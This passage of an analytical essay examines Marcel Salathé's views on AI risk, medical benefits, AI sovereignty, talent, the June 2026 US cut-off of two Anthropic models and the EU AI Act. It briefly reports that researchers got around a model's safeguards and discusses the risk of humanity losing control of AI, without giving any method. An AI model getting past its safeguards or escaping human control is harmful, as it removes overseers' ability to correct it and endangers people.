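Salathé has distrusted AI companies since at least 2017. *Is reliable artificial intelligence possible?* (Sanctuary, 2017), an EPFL text dated 15 March and written for a talk he gave at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, contains his remark that nobody can hold AI accountable once it is "privatized". He saw AI as both the algorithm and the data it learned from, and he wanted both to be public. One danger he had in mind was that tiny changes to an image, practically invisible to the eye, can make a neural network misclassify it, which could be serious if the image shows a patient's skin.

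In an undated column for the health magazine *In Vivo*, apparently from about the same time, Salathé makes a similar case about medical data. He writes that whoever controls the data controls the AI, and he hopes that doctors, researchers, companies and patients will share this control so that it doesn't end up with "a few commercial players".

The fear of regulatory capture continues this line of thought, since rules that only the largest companies can afford would leave AI in the hands of those few players. The remedy has changed. In 2017 Salathé wanted outsiders to check what the companies build. Amodei's first proposal would allow some outsiders to do so, though far from everyone, and one would expect the Salathé of 2017 to welcome this as a start and ask for more. In the ATS report, however, he treats the leaders' call for rules as a reason for suspicion.

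Salathé's 2017 remark also makes his new confidence harder to defend. If outsiders can't check a private system for bias, they also can't check whether it will stay under control. Salathé is an outsider to Anthropic and OpenAI, like nearly all of their critics, so by his own standard he lacks the information to call the risk basically zero.

### Longer lives through medicine

Salathé's hopeful argument comes from his own field. He expects progress on antiviral drugs and new antibiotics, and says that our understanding of medical processes is "exploding". Companies are investing in this. On 28 September, less than two weeks after the interview, Roche told investors that it would use more AI to speed up its research, according to Swissinfo's *AI at heart of Roche's future strategy* (2026). This is only a plan, but Salathé's general expectation is reasonable.

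In a statement to members of the New York City Council on 5 October, Coxon said that AI could bring "enormous benefits" and that humanity will probably lose control of it, which could end in extinction. UnserTirol24's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor „Auslöschung der Menschheit“* (2026) reports both claims. They are compatible, because a technology can cure millions of people for ten years and then kill everyone. The cures therefore don't tell us how likely the disaster is.

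AI's medical benefits do matter for the decision whether to slow down, because a delay would postpone them. Suppose AI will lead to medicines that save a million lives a year, and a slowdown postpones them by one year. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If the risk is 10%, the delay has to remove only about one eight-hundredth of it. If the risk is 1 in 8,000, the delay would have to eliminate it just to break even. So the medical benefits are a good reason not to slow down if the risk is close to zero, but they aren't evidence that it is.

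Biological weapons are the one exception. Amodei's January essay lists individuals who use AI to create them among the dangers, and better antivirals, if doctors had them in time, would directly reduce part of that risk by making an attack less deadly. As an epidemiologist, Salathé could have emphasized this. But the knowledge that helps a laboratory design a drug against a virus may also help someone design the virus. Salathé did tell the Tages-Anzeiger that dictators could get hold of powerful AI, and he counts this among the real risks, along with the effects on jobs.

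## AI sovereignty, talent, and what Switzerland and Europe should do

If Salathé is right that AI will be enormously important and won't kill us, a government's main worry is getting its share of the benefits. Many governments now want AI sovereignty, which he defines as a country's ability to decide on AI development and use without outside constraint. He thinks nearly all of them should give up on it and invest in people.

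### The emperor's new clothes

Salathé made this case in 2025 in *AI Sovereignty: The Emperor Has No Clothes*, an essay in Engineering Prompts. He was hearing about AI sovereignty every week, and felt more and more like the child in the fairy tale who can see that the emperor is naked. In his view no country has it except the United States and possibly China, and the others have no realistic way to get it. He lists six requirements, and his verdict on Switzerland covers most of them:

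- Substantial computing power under the country's direct control.
- Computing infrastructure that other nations can't restrict. Switzerland makes no chips.
- Large amounts of data. Switzerland is small and cares about privacy.
- Many good engineers and researchers. This is the only requirement that he thinks Switzerland meets.
- Rules free of outside pressure. Switzerland can write its own, but EU rules shape them heavily and the Swiss have no say in those.
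- Energy independence, which Switzerland also lacks.

He adds that money and political will alone can't close these gaps, because building a chip industry takes decades of experience and attitudes to privacy are deeply held.

He is a little hard on his own country. Researchers trained the Swiss language model Apertus on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer in Lugano, according to ICTjournal's *L’infrastructure IA suisse est trop fragmentée* (2026). A foreign government can't take back a computer already in Lugano, although it can block the chips for the next one. So Switzerland partly meets the first requirement but not the second.

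The United States receives less scrutiny, though its AI companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their most advanced chips. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the AI superpowers. If we take Salathé's list literally, no country is sovereign, so we learn little about Switzerland from the fact that it isn't either. It is more useful to ask how dependent a country is, and on whom.

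Salathé judges the EU differently because he thinks that, with 450 million people, it is big enough to match or exceed what the United States can do. He finds the lack of decisive action "incredibly disappointing". He wants a "go big or go home" effort from the EU, so local projects don't impress him much in this context. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which includes a four-tier sovereignty framework for the cloud services that public bodies buy, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks. This may send some public money to European providers, but purchasing rules fall far short of the effort Salathé wants.

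### From a switch to a spectrum

Later in 2025 Salathé published a follow-up, *AI Sovereignty Is a Spectrum, Not a Switch*. In the opening, which Reletter reproduces, he writes that his argument "easily lends itself to misinterpretation" and imagines a reader asking whether he opposes investing in chips. Evidently he doesn't, since he objects to the illusion of complete independence, and a country can still reduce its dependence.

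This is both a clarification and a concession. The first essay required a country to decide "fully independently", an all-or-nothing standard by which he could say that Switzerland has no AI sovereignty. If sovereignty is a spectrum, Switzerland has some and could have more.

Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (February 2026) similarly defines AI sovereignty as "a spectrum of strategies" that improve a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Salathé's title places sovereignty itself on a scale, while the Brookings definition refers to a range of policies. The difference is small but useful, because a government can choose its policies even though it can't choose its country's size.

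The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges AI sovereignty more concretely, by whether a state can still switch providers, impose conditions, adapt the technology to its needs and take part in making international rules. Switzerland could do reasonably well on these criteria without having a chip factory.

### Talent sovereignty

Salathé's alternative is talent sovereignty, a strong national supply of people who can build with whatever AI is available. Ideally they are good enough to attract partners and investors from abroad. He gives four reasons for putting talent first:

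1. Skilled people can quickly build products on top of existing AI. Selling chips is good business, but he expects applications to create most of the wealth in the long run.
2. They can adapt foreign AI to local values and laws.
3. They bring AI into the rest of the economy, if nobody gets in their way.
4. Because talent matters so much, a country's first task is to invest in education and research.

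The fourth point follows from the other three and depends mostly on the first, which is a bet on who will keep the profits. Salathé's bet succeeds only if enough good models compete. If a handful of companies own the best models, they can raise their prices or copy the most successful applications.

Chatham House similarly advises middle powers to rely on human capital and research, combined with strategic partnerships. But it also counts talent among the things these countries lack, so they can't easily substitute it for chips.

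Talent also doesn't give a country much to bargain with, because a country full of excellent AI users is a good customer but not one its suppliers need. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) is as sceptical as Salathé about owning everything, but recommends that a country specialise until others can't do without it. The Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* calls sovereignty a pipe dream and says Europe should use choke points such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need.

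Salathé uses CSRankings, which ranks universities by their computer science publications, to argue that governments neglect talent. In the ranking for 2015 to 2025, American universities dominate the top, and no EU university is in the first 20. He admits that there is more to technology than computer science and more to talent than conference papers. A further problem is that the ranking counts what professors publish, so it doesn't measure how many capable engineers a university trains or whether they stay in the country.

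This result doesn't cover Switzerland, which isn't in the EU. Salathé thinks Switzerland has done reasonably well. EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* cites two broader talent rankings, by the business schools INSEAD and IMD, that both put the country first. He therefore mostly advises the Swiss to preserve what they have, and he calls recent talk of cuts to education and research "deeply concerning".

EPFL would benefit from the spending he recommends. He had already defended universities and discussed the cuts in the podcast episode Swisspreneur's *Universities Are the Key to Switzerland’s Success* (2024). But EPFL would probably also get money from a large national programme for sovereign AI, which he argues against pursuing. Chatham House, which has no stake in Swiss university funding, also recommends investing in people, so the advice doesn't depend on his position.

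### The cut-off of June 2026

One reader who agreed with the 2025 essay complained in the comments about losing an hour with a customer to hypothetical questions such as "what if the US pulls the plug tomorrow". The US government did something close to that on 12 June 2026.

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models running, the British radio station LBC reported.

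The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic replied that rival models were about as good at finding minor bugs in code. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

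In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told governments at a summit in India that they could get sovereign AI by adopting American technology. He promised infrastructure, data and models "within your borders, under your control", according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. His promise was harder to believe after June. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch", and that the episode strengthened the case for AI sovereignty.

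It also confirmed Salathé's diagnosis, since customers in Switzerland and the EU had no say. But it weakened the case for his remedy, which is for talented people to build a country's products on foreign platforms. The better they do this, the more of the economy has a problem when a platform disappears. Skill was no protection either, because the order was based on nationality, and even a brilliant Swiss engineer at Anthropic's own offices lost access.

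Talent does help companies cope with losing access to a model. Good engineers can design a product to run on several models and test the alternatives in advance. A company that has done this gets somewhat worse results for 18 days, while one that hasn't may have no product. Engineers can also download an open model and run it on their own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts writes that some nations are considering building their own AI on Chinese open-source code (UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*). They would depend on China for new versions but keep the copy they have.

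All this requires an alternative to switch to. In June it was easy to find one, because only two models from one company were unavailable. If the United States restricted all its leading models for a year, a country would need good open models and enough computers to run them. A Korea Times column about the June order has the right idea in its title, *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*. Salathé's spectrum leaves room for such options, but his first essay leaves less, because he ends it by saying that control over a country's own computing infrastructure won't determine its success.

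### What Apertus gives Switzerland

Apertus is one such option. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first version in September 2025. Salathé's first sovereignty essay praises the Swiss project as the kind of targeted initiative that makes sense. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a set of slides dated 21 May, Salathé (2026) calls Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world but says that, for resource and legal reasons, it can't compare with commercial models.

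"Fully open" means that the developers disclose the whole process. Many other open models are released with their finished parameters but without their training data. With Apertus, outsiders can examine the training data for bias, which is what Salathé asked for in 2017. Switzerland also gets a model that nobody abroad can switch off, and people who know how to train one, which is talent sovereignty in practice. Martin Jaggi, an EPFL professor who presents the project in Qorus' *Switzerland and AI* (2026), also emphasises that Apertus works in many languages.

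Apertus doesn't replace the best commercial models. During the June cut-off, a Swiss office could have used it to summarise letters, but a company that relied on Fable 5 for its hardest programming tasks would have needed another model. Switzerland also still depends on foreign chips, because Alps runs on Nvidia's. And it took a year for the researchers to get direct feedback from real-world use, which began when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo, in September 2026 (Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). The next major version is due this winter.

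Sabine Süsstrunk, who heads the Swiss Science Council and EPFL's computer science school, told ICTjournal that Switzerland's computing resources are too fragmented. When every institution builds its own system, they duplicate each other's work while computing gets more expensive. A researcher in Geneva who needs more computing power should be able to move a project to Alps without rewriting everything, but the systems aren't currently compatible enough.

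Süsstrunk also counts people as infrastructure. Historians may have a lot of data, but they can't all become AI experts, so someone has to work out which tools and how much computing power they need for their questions. Salathé's view is similar, except that he ranks people above machines and she doesn't. For a country that already has both the people and the machines, getting its existing computers to work together may be one of the cheaper ways to become less dependent.

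### The AI Act and the fear of missing out

In November 2026 Salathé wrote about Europe as a whole in an article in Atlantico. According to the article's introduction, the real risk is that Europe will be so paralysed by fear that it misses the industrial revolution of its generation. Atlantico lists catastrophism, regulatory capture and the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, among the article's subjects. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for risky ones such as software that selects job applicants, and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models.

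Salathé is suspicious of such rules. According to the ATS report in Corriere del Ticino, he told the Tages-Anzeiger in September that a legal framework can be entirely in the interest of the "AI bosses". Because EU rules shape Swiss ones, a bad European law would be a problem for Switzerland too.

But his own evidence suggests that the Act isn't the main reason Europe is behind. The university ranking covers 2015 to 2025, and the Act only came into force in August 2024. In the 2025 essay he blamed weak investment in research and a lack of bold action, and repealing the Act would fix neither. The Act could still slow down the companies that apply AI, which he expects to generate the wealth. The Global Governance Institute says the EU recently watered down the Act with a "digital omnibus", and sees this as a sign of anxiety that strict rules could strangle innovation.

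The best case for the AI Act starts with drug makers such as Roche, the company Salathé used to mock the AI bosses. Drug makers follow much stricter rules than the Act's, and they have still made Switzerland rich. Patients take a new medicine partly because a regulator has checked it. Hospitals and banks might adopt AI sooner for the same reason, though this is still more a hope than a finding. The Act also gives start-ups one set of rules across the EU instead of 27.

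The Act is also an exercise of sovereignty. The EU can impose conditions on foreign companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people. This ability is on Carnegie's list, and talent alone doesn't provide it. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. In 2017 Salathé said that nobody could hold privatised AI accountable. A public authority that can inspect the models at least partly addresses that problem.

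Others share his distrust of the companies but reach the opposite conclusion. The Swiss journalist Bruno Giussani also calls the tech bosses' appeals hypocritical and considers a "Terminator" scenario unrealistic, but he wants regulation because AI could cause social and economic chaos (TicinoNews' *L'allarme delle Big Tech sull'IA?* (2026)). Angela Müller, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, blames intensive lobbying for Switzerland's delay in introducing rules (Heimann, in *KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt*). If the lobbyists work for the industry, companies in Switzerland are fighting rules that, on Salathé's theory, should benefit the biggest of them.

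The Swiss government wants a middle way. In SATW's *Geneva as a stage*, Thomas Schneider, deputy director of the Federal Office of Communications, says that smart regulation and innovation are compatible. Switzerland plans to present its approach at the AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

Other AI researchers share Salathé's fear that Europe will miss out. In June 2026 some of them published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe risks economic and political irrelevance because it doesn't compete at the frontier of AI. *Europe 2031* projected an American access restriction for 2029, but it came within days of publication (Hendrix (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*). *Europe 2031* calls for Europe to compete in building the most advanced AI, whereas Salathé tells most countries to build on what others make. But he thinks the EU as a whole is large enough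 to try, and he is annoyed that it hasn't.

Countries that start late can catch up. Germany industrialised decades after Britain but had overtaken it in steel and chemicals by 1914. AI could leave latecomers less time if it speeds up research, including research on AI itself, so that the leaders keep pulling ahead. But self-improving AI is also what Hubinger fears, so this reason to hurry is hard to reconcile with Salathé's view that the existential risk is basically zero.
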